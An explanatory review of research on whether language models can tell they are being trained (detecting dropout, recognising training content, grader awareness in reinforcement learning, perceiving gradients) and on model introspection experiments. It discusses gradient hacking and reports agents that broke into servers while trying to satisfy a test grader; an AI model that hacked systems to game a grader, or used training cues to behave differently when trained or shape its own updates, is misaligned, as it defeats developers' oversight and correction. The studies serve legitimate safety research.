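In Olmo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published copies from throughout training, the ability to locate the disturbance appeared late in pretraining. Earlier copies could already answer the easy questions about content but located the disturbance no better than chance. No one had trained the model for this task, so the ability seems to have come from ordinary text prediction.

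#### Detecting it without a comparison

In a second experiment, each model saw a single sentence and had to say whether a disturbance had occurred. With undisturbed sentences, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest dropout that still left comprehension intact, most models answered "yes" at least 66% of the time, and with noise they did so at least 95.9% of the time. The disturbance didn't make the models answer "yes" to everything, since they seldom did when asked, for example, whether an English sentence was in French.

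Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 31B and Olmo 3.1 32B did less well. Olmo hardly ever reported a disturbance, although it could locate one. The cause seems to be an intermediate stage of its chat training, which used pairs of better and worse answers. After that stage, the model answered "no" more often to any question without a clear answer, including whether a coin had landed on heads. Its threshold for answering "yes" had risen, without any loss of sensitivity to the disturbance.

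Even the successful results are weak evidence about whether a model is being trained when training is rare. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 66% of disturbed sentences and 12.6% of undisturbed ones, and 1% of its passes are training passes with dropout. A "yes" would then raise the probability of training from 1% to only 5%.

#### Naming the disturbance

To use dropout as a sign of training, a model also has to distinguish it from other disturbances, such as the Gaussian noise that developers sometimes add when a model is in use. This was much harder, and most models did slightly better than chance on average. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became more accurate on both dropout and Gaussian noise as the disturbance got stronger.

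Qwen3-32B almost always answered "dropout", whether dropout or noise had been applied. At the strongest settings, it was right about dropout 99% of the time and about noise 14.5% of the time, an average of 57%. It did much better when the researchers called the two options "masking" and "jitter", identifying noise correctly up to 86.7% of the time. None of 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern.

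Most of the models improved when the prompt included labelled examples, and three of them passed 75%. The two Qwen models learned less well when the labels were swapped, which suggests that they already associated each disturbance with the right word. Fornasiere and colleagues aren't surprised that the activations differ between the two disturbances, since a simple probe should be able to detect the difference. They can't yet explain how a model that never trained with dropout connects the disturbance to the word.

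#### Dropout at realistic strengths

The original transformer, the design behind today's language models, used a dropout rate of 0.1 in its standard version. For each of the eight models, the table gives the highest rate tested at which the model was still at chance in locating the disturbed sentence, and the highest rate at which it could still answer the easy questions about content.

| Model | Highest rate with no measured effect | Highest rate that left comprehension intact |
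|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.012 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.36 | 0.86 |

The classic dropout rate of 0.1 is above the first limit for only two of the eight models, so the impressive results mostly come from rates several times higher.

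The set-up also differs from training in ways that could make dropout either harder or easier to recognise. Training applies dropout to the whole text, leaving no undisturbed part for comparison, whereas in these experiments the rest of the prompt was always clean. But a long training text would give a model thousands of disturbed tokens to work with, not about 15. A model that had trained with dropout might also be better at recognising it, a question Fornasiere and colleagues leave for future work.

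This issue doesn't arise for many current language models, because their developers don't use dropout. Some developers still do, and Fornasiere and colleagues cite Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 (2026) as a large model that uses the classic form. They noted in an earlier version of their paper that this clue is relatively easy to remove. A developer can train without dropout or occasionally switch it on outside training.

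A model that detects dropout perfectly can tell only which mode it is running in, not whether its weights will be updated. All of these experiments used dropout with no update afterwards, so a model that took dropout as proof of training would have been wrong every time.

### Recognising training from its content

The input usually reveals more than the mode does. A web page that begins in the middle of a menu and has no chat format around it looks like pretraining data, while a question about a delayed train looks like it came from a user. The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) includes a group of tasks called "stages" that test whether models can make this kind of judgement from a text. Fornasiere and colleagues write that, before their own experiments, researchers had tested training awareness only through text classification.

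Fine-tuning on example answers can provide another clue. The program presents someone else's answer as if the model had written it, and the model may have given some of the words in that answer a very low probability. A model that noticed this could infer that it wasn't the author. But the same thing happens outside training when a developer writes the start of an answer for the model to continue, or when a user carries on a conversation that began with a different model. The clue also weakens during training, because each update makes the model more likely to write answers like the examples.

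#### Why reinforcement learning is different

In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer first and trains on it later. It produces the answer token by token, as it would for a user, and a grader scores the result. The training program then runs a new forward pass over the finished text, followed by a backward pass and an update that makes well-scored answers more likely and badly scored ones less likely. Other updates may have changed the weights since the answer was written.

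The model therefore writes its answer in one set of forward passes, and the backward pass directly follows a later one. If dropout is active only in that later pass, a model that noticed it there couldn't change the answer, because the answer is already written. To write something different because it was in training, the model would need a clue while writing. The most obvious place for one is the task itself, such as a programming exercise in an isolated test environment with automated checks on the result.

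Recent models do seem to notice signs that they are being trained. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and safety tests, Anthropic reports that its recent models "can distinguish the training and deployment distributions" (quoted by Fornasiere and colleagues). According to the September card for the 5.1 versions, which they also quote, "the majority of the long agentic coding episodes are grader aware" at the start of reinforcement learning. "Grader aware" presumably means that the model took into account that something would score its work.

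A network that can distinguish two distributions can still be wrong about individual inputs. A user who asks a chatbot to fix a bug in a program with automated tests may give it nearly the same input as a training exercise would. If the inputs, weights and mode are all identical, the argument about matched passes applies, and the model can't do better than the starting odds.

Grading is also different from training, because developers sometimes grade models only to measure them, without updating their weights. Fornasiere and colleagues mention the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers during a cybersecurity test in 2026 while reasoning about how to satisfy the test's grader. Such agents may be right that something is grading them, but this is better evidence that they are in some kind of test or training exercise than that their weights are about to be updated.

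### What it would take to observe the gradient

Knowing that an update will follow is less demanding than knowing what the update will be. The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss would grow with each weight. For a layer that multiplies its incoming activations by a matrix of weights, the rate for the weight that connects unit j to unit i is

δ_i × h_j,

where h_j is the incoming activation and δ_i is the rate at which the loss would grow if unit i's output grew. The forward pass computes h. It does not compute δ, which depends on the loss and on every layer between this one and the output.

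In a language model, δ for each logit is that token's probability, with 1 subtracted if the token came next. If the model gives cat, dog and fox probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the next word is "dog", then δ is 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1. The model has enough information to work out the three probabilities but hasn't yet received the word "dog".

One position after predicting a token, a network has seen the actual token and can use attention to access its earlier state. It could therefore in principle reconstruct some of the errors that training on the text would correct. But it could do the same with text that a user pasted into a finished chatbot. This would give it the gradient that would apply if someone trained on the text, which isn't evidence that anyone will.

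The reconstruction would also cover only a small part of the real update. A program typically combines the gradients from a whole batch, and the network processing one document has no access to the others. In reinforcement learning, the update also depends on a score that does not exist while the model is writing, and a good score and a bad one can push the same answer's probability in opposite directions.

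A rough guess at the gradient is easier. Singhal, Cheung and colleagues estimate gradients without computing a loss or knowing the right label in *How to Guess a Gradient*. Their method relies on the large overlap between the directions in which gradients and activations vary, and one version uses random mixtures of activations as guesses. The formula above helps to explain the overlap, because h is one of the gradient's two factors. These guesses narrow down what an update might look like, but a network can't use them to tell whether one will happen.

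A more direct approach is to give the network its gradient as an input. Africa (2026) proposes this in *What does a gradient feel like?* but has not tested it. The gradient for all the weights is far too large to fit into the model's internal state, so Africa would use the gradient for the activations at one layer, which has as many numbers as the state at that layer.

Training a model to describe such a gradient requires examples of gradients with correct descriptions. To make an example, Africa would take a prompt and a corrected answer, compute the gradient, and add it to the model's state without changing any weights. (The addition would have to point against the gradient to reduce the loss.) If this made "Paris" more likely and "London" less likely, a stronger model might label the gradient a correction from the UK to France. Africa would then train the model to produce that label, using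 a small add-on that feeds in the gradient.

To check that the model isn't just guessing from the prompt, Africa would insert the gradient from a mistake about history while the model reads a question about biology. The test would succeed if the model reported pressure to correct a historical date.

That test would rule out guesses based on the prompt, but the model might still succeed without recognising the gradient as a gradient. Adding the gradient to the state changes which words the model is likely to write, and the labels come from that change. The model could therefore mention a date because the addition made dates more probable. The same doubt applies to experiments on whether models can detect concepts that researchers inject with steering vectors. Africa thinks gradients differ from steering vectors in origin and in their effect on the model, but accepts that in this design the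 model would be interpreting similar things.

Africa is partly motivated by gradient hacking, which EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* describes as some part of a network intentionally shaping the training process so that reducing the loss also serves a different objective. Africa argues that a model would first have to perceive its gradient to do this with any precision. A successful experiment would show that a model can learn to interpret a gradient it is given, but not that it has access to one during ordinary training, where the program computes the gradient after the forward pass and does not feed it back to the model as input. Even a supplied gradient would not prove that the model was being trained, because the researcher could insert it without changing any weights.

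## Whether a language model can report what its activations show

A model can produce the right words without recognising anything, which casts doubt on Africa's proposed test and also on much simpler statements. If someone pastes the first page of *Moby-Dick* into a chatbot and asks whether it has seen the text before, it will probably say yes. That reply might depend on a recognition signal in its activations, or it might just be what people usually write about a famous novel.

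Accuracy alone doesn't show that a model's report about itself comes from inspecting its activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer. If its developers trained it to give that description, it can do so without inspecting anything.

### Comparing a model with an outsider

A model has privileged access to a fact about itself if it can report the fact and an equally informed outsider can't. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) define the outsider as a stronger model that has the first model's training data and receives the same question. They couldn't provide all that data, so they gave the outsider thousands of examples of the first model's behaviour instead.

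The questions were about what a model would write in a hypothetical situation. For example, one might ask for the second character of the model's continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing the continuation first. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 30,000 such questions about itself, fine-tuned a different model on the same questions and answers, and tested both on new datasets.

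| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Predicting itself | Predicted by the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one of them being more capable. More examples hardly helped GPT-4o predict Llama, with accuracy levelling off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

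Binder and colleagues then changed how GPT-4o behaved by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which were about GPT-4o's behaviour. GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, so it wasn't just repeating what it had learned about itself earlier.

The ability is narrow. Before the fine-tuning, GPT-4o did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Even afterwards, models couldn't predict properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. In predicting whether Llama would give in to hints or to a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

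Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. To report the second character of its continuation, a model would work out the continuation as usual and then take that character. This would explain the failures on long outputs, which don't fit into one forward pass. It would also give the model an advantage over outsiders without inspecting its own state. A model could judge whether it knows a person in much the same way, by starting to retrieve facts about them.

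### A much closer outsider

GPT-4o and Llama differ in almost every way, so each is a poor stand-in for the other. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that similar models should predict each other better, and that every model is most similar to itself. A model's advantage at predicting itself might therefore reflect only this similarity.

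They tested 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion weights and no extra training, on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. For each pair, they measured how much more probable the model rated one sentence than the other, then asked it in words which was better English. They also compared each model's answers with the probabilities of other models, including near-twins such as OLMo models trained in the same way from different random starting weights. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its stated preferences should follow them more closely than they follow a near-twin's.

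Song and colleagues found that the correlation between stated preferences and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. Once they accounted for how similar two models' probabilities were, a model's own probabilities were no better than the other model's at predicting its stated preferences. The result was the same when the models chose between two possible next words, whether the text came from Wikipedia, recent news, nonsense sentences or random sequences of words.

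This weakens the claim that an untrained model's opinions about a text reflect its own probabilities, but it doesn't contradict Binder and colleagues, who found their effect only after fine-tuning. Log-likelihood is the simplest recognition signal, and if a model can't report its own better than a nearly identical model could, its remark that a passage "sounds familiar" deserves little weight. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) claims, however, that newer frontier models do have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they tend to respond, though their performance doesn't transfer easily between tasks.

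A system much simpler than a language model can sometimes predict the model's internal states better than the model itself can. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined a study of prompts that contradict something a model has learned, such as by giving Rome as the capital of France. The original researchers had used the model's activations to sort these prompts into three groups by how strongly the model held the learned belief. When the model could predict the group after seeing some examples, they took this as evidence of introspection. Singh and colleagues trained a linear probe that received only the representations of "France" and "Rome" from before the first layer. The probe was right 50% of the time for Llama 3 70B and 57% for Gemma 3 27B, while the models themselves were right 46% and 48% of the time. Singh and colleagues suspect that the probe was using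 something like how common the names are, so a model that appears to report a conflict with its beliefs could be guessing from the same cue.

### Injecting a concept

To avoid cues in the input, Lindsey changed a model's activations and left the text the same. To get a vector for a concept such as "dust", he recorded the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model in a new prompt that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, he added the vector while the model read the end of this prompt and wrote its reply.

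A trial counted as a success if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The order matters because a model injected with the concept "dust", for example, may write about dust and could then infer the injection from its own words. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

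In one failed trial with the vector for "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had plainly affected the output, but the model's report was wrong.

Lindsey requires that a report be accurate, that it depend causally on the state it describes, and that this influence not pass through the model's earlier output. Successful trials meet all three conditions. He also wants the model to represent the fact that it has a thought about dust, rather than just have an urge to write "dust". He acknowledges that the experiments offer only indirect evidence of this.

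### What a detection amounts to

An injection might simply push a model towards answering "yes", whatever the question. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in Llama 3.1 8B. A strong injection at the first layer raised the logit for "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 when the model was asked whether it had detected an injected thought, and by 3.22 when it was asked whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. The two effects had a correlation of 0.999 across all 40 combinations of layer and injection strength.

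After an adjustment for its usual preference for "no", the small model was 97.3% accurate on the first question, which would have looked excellent without the second question. Its unadjusted preference for "no" was 3.96, so on average it was still more likely to deny the injection.

These results invalidate the yes-or-no test for that model. They don't overturn Lindsey's result, because he ran a similar control on Opus 4.1 and the injections didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. A smaller concern is that a push towards "yes" could tip an uncertain answer about injected thoughts without changing the answer to an easy question like the one about breathing underwater.

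Hahami and colleagues also asked questions that a model couldn't answer correctly just by being pushed towards "yes". When they injected a vector into one of ten numbered sentences, Llama identified the sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It picked the stronger of two injections up to 83% of the time. Both abilities disappeared when they injected the vectors in later layers. Like the dropout experiments, this supports the claim that a model's answers can depend on where its activations changed.

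However, locating an injection may not require much. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B a similar task with nine sentences and trained a linear probe to find the altered sentence from the activations at the last position. The table shows the results at several points in training.

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
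|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The information was easy to read from the activations long before the model could report it, and some of it was there before any training. A model that answers correctly may therefore be using an easily read trace, so a correct answer doesn't show that it can inspect the rest of its computation. A wrong answer also proves little, because accuracy can depend on where the injection is made. When Rubin and colleagues moved it from layer 0 to layer 6, the released model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%.

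#### Something unusual, but what?

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on large open models. The models could detect an injection even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple", and came earlier in the reply than correct ones. In Lindsey's experiments, when a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals reported a thought that no one had injected, "apple" was also one of its two most frequent guesses, so it looks like a default answer. These findings support the claim that models detect injections but weaken the claim that they can identify the content of their own states.

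Singh and colleagues question whether Lindsey's experiment shows that models detect injections. Every injection also makes the model's state unusual, so a model that noticed only this would score just as well. They added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported an injected thought in this condition too. When the researchers added "textual manipulation" as a third possible answer, Llama scored near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

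This is good evidence that a "yes" from these models doesn't mean "someone changed my activations". But it may understate what they can tell apart. The sentence about the obsession was in the prompt, so a model could have got that condition right by reading it. Failing to do so suggests that the models had trouble with the question as well as with their own states. In a different task, Lindsey found that Claude models could repeat a sentence word for word and also name an unrelated concept injected while they read it, which shows that they can separate text from injected content to some extent.

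In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how a model detects an injected concept. In the layers soon after the injection, the concept activates features they call evidence carriers, which suppress "gate" features in late layers. These gate features otherwise promote the answer "no". Similarly, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a familiar name suppresses a default refusal. The base model lacks the circuit, so it seems to develop in later training. Removing the directions responsible for refusals substantially improved detection, which suggests that ordinary tests underestimate the ability.

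Macar and colleagues conclude that the models really detect anomalies and aren't exploiting a shallow flaw in the test. This counts against the explanation that the models are merely pushed towards answering "yes", but is compatible with Singh and colleagues' view that the models notice irregularity in general.

Singh and colleagues also require, for introspection in a strong sense, that the model represent something *about* its own representations. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a state's norm passes a threshold, which would be reliable but wouldn't monitor anything in the sense they mean. This distinction matters less for deciding whether to trust a model's report, because a report can be reliable without such monitoring, just as a smoke alarm can be reliable without a concept of smoke.

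### Recognising its own writing

Developers and users can insert words into a conversation as if the model had written them. Lindsey used this to test whether a model can distinguish its own output from inserted text. He showed the model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and inserted a random word, such as "bread", as its answer. When he asked whether the model had meant to say that, it normally called the word an accident.

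In other trials, he injected the concept of bread into the activations for the original sentence, before the forced answer. Opus 4.1 then more often accepted that it had meant to say the word, sometimes inventing an explanation of why it had come to mind. Injecting an unrelated concept didn't have this effect, nor did injecting bread after the forced answer. The visible conversation was the same throughout, so the model's judgement must have depended partly on its earlier activations.

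Those activations might contain something like a plan to say "bread", or they might only make "bread" more probable, and so less unexpected, at that point. Either way, the report depends on an internal state as well as the text.

A model has no such earlier activations for text it wrote in another conversation. Writing the text didn't change its weights, so unless a developer later trained the model on that text, it has to judge from the text itself whether it was the writer. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models can recognise their own text to some extent, but Hahami and colleagues describe such abilities as brittle and sensitive to the format of the question.

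An obvious candidate for the cue is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Text that a model samples from its own probabilities is, on average, more probable under that model than under any other:

average of [log p(x) − log q(x)] = Σ p(x) log (p(x) / q(x)) ≥ 0,

where p is the model that wrote the text, q is another model and the sum runs over all possible texts. Suppose p starts a sentence with "However" 60% of the time and "But" 40% of the time, while q does so 30% and 70% of the time. Over many sentences by p, the average log-likelihood of this word is −0.67 nats under p and −0.87 under q. The perplexities are 1.96 and 2.38.

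Without q for comparison, low perplexity is weak evidence that a model wrote a text, just as it is weak evidence that the text was in its training data. A model that relied on perplexity alone would misclassify nursery rhymes as its own output because they are easy to predict.

Researchers could test whether perplexity explains the recognition by pairing a model's texts with others of the same length, topic and perplexity. If accuracy fell to chance, perplexity or something closely tied to it would be enough to explain the recognition. If accuracy stayed above chance, the model might be recognising the style of chatbots in general, in which case a different chatbot should do about as well. The result would point to privileged access only if the model did better than that second chatbot.

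### Training a model to report

Spontaneous reports are hard to check because nobody knows which internal quantity, if any, they refer to. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained models to answer questions whose answers a researcher can read directly from the computation. He compares this ability to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are.

Many of the questions concern routing. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many small subnetworks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. A question might be which expert ranked highest in layer 17 for the word "cat" in the previous message. Training changes the weights, which can change the right answer, so Geiping took each answer from the same forward pass he used to compute the loss. A stored answer would have described an earlier state of the model, and the text would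 have been the model's only basis for learning to predict it.

The table gives results for LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a small model with 32 experts per layer, after training on conversations. The lookup column shows the score from always giving the most frequent answer in the training data for that token and question.

| Question about a token | Guessing | Lookup | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked expert in a given layer | 3.1% | 19.0% | 62.8% |
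| Likeliest next token that did not in fact follow | <0.01% | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| Entropy of the next-token prediction | 5.6% | 21.8% | 53.8% |
| Probability given to the actual next token | 1.0% | 26.3% | 36.1% |
| Leading expert's share of the routing weight | 1.0% | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| Probability of the next token, read from an earlier layer | 1.0% | 76.5% | 78.1% |

The last row has the highest accuracy, but it is among the least impressive results because the lookup table does nearly as well. The fourth row is the most relevant to recognition, since log-likelihood is calculated from these probabilities. On that task, the model learned only a modest amount beyond what the lookup table provides.

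A lookup table is also a weak outside baseline, because it ignores the rest of the sentence. A better test keeps the text fixed and lets the internal state vary. Running a text in a batch with others instead of alone can cause tiny rounding differences, which can change which expert is selected when two are nearly tied. The trained model named one of the two tied experts but could only guess which had been selected. When Geiping forced changes in the routing, the models trained on conversations scored above chance, except when he replaced the top expert with a random one. So the reports seem to depend partly on the actual state, but not to track its smallest changes.

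When a model has been trained to give a report, we know what the report is about and how often it is wrong, as with the reports of training stage that Llama learned to give. Such reports show that the model can put the information into words, but not that it could do so before the training or that it used the information for anything. A spontaneous report that passes the right controls would be better evidence about the original model, but usually no one has measured how often such reports are wrong.

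### Checking "I do not know this person"

Suppose a chatbot gives this reply to a question about Joren Palvette, the invented midfielder. The reply's value as evidence about the model's recognition signal depends first on how often the model gives the same reply about other people. If its developers made it cautious about biographies, it might do so for 95 of 100 people whose names produce a weak familiarity signal, but also for 60 of 100 whose names produce a strong one. Starting from even odds, the reply would then raise the probability that the signal is weak only to 95 / (95 + 60) = 61%. This worry is realistic, because Gemma-4 declined most questions about real people. Asking the model which of two names is more familiar, in both orders, removes the effect of its general reluctance to answer.

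The next check is whether another system can predict the model's reply. If a classifier given only the spelling of a name can do so, or a different language model can, the reply needn't reveal anything about this model in particular. Researchers could make a near-perfect comparison by fine-tuning a copy of the model on match reports that mention Palvette. When both are asked about him in the same words, the copy should say that it knows him and the original should still say that it doesn't. The match reports shouldn't contain questions and answers about whether anyone knows Palvette, because the copy could then learn the reply without learning to recognise him.

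The researchers should also change the signal directly, at the last token of the name and by no more than it differs between real names. Strengthening it should make the model stop denying that it knows Palvette, and weakening it should make the model deny knowing Michael Jordan. Random changes of the same size shouldn't have these effects, and changing the signal shouldn't alter answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions. To test whether the model is just responding to anything unusual, they could put Jordan's name in a bizarre sentence, or disturb the activations in some other way, and check that the model still says it knows him.

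A reply that passes all these tests reports how strongly the model recognises the name, which may not match what it can say about the person. Lindsey notes that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the mechanism that determines whether the model knows an entity seems to operate separately from those that retrieve facts about it. A model could therefore accurately report a weak recognition signal for an obscure footballer and still name his club if asked.
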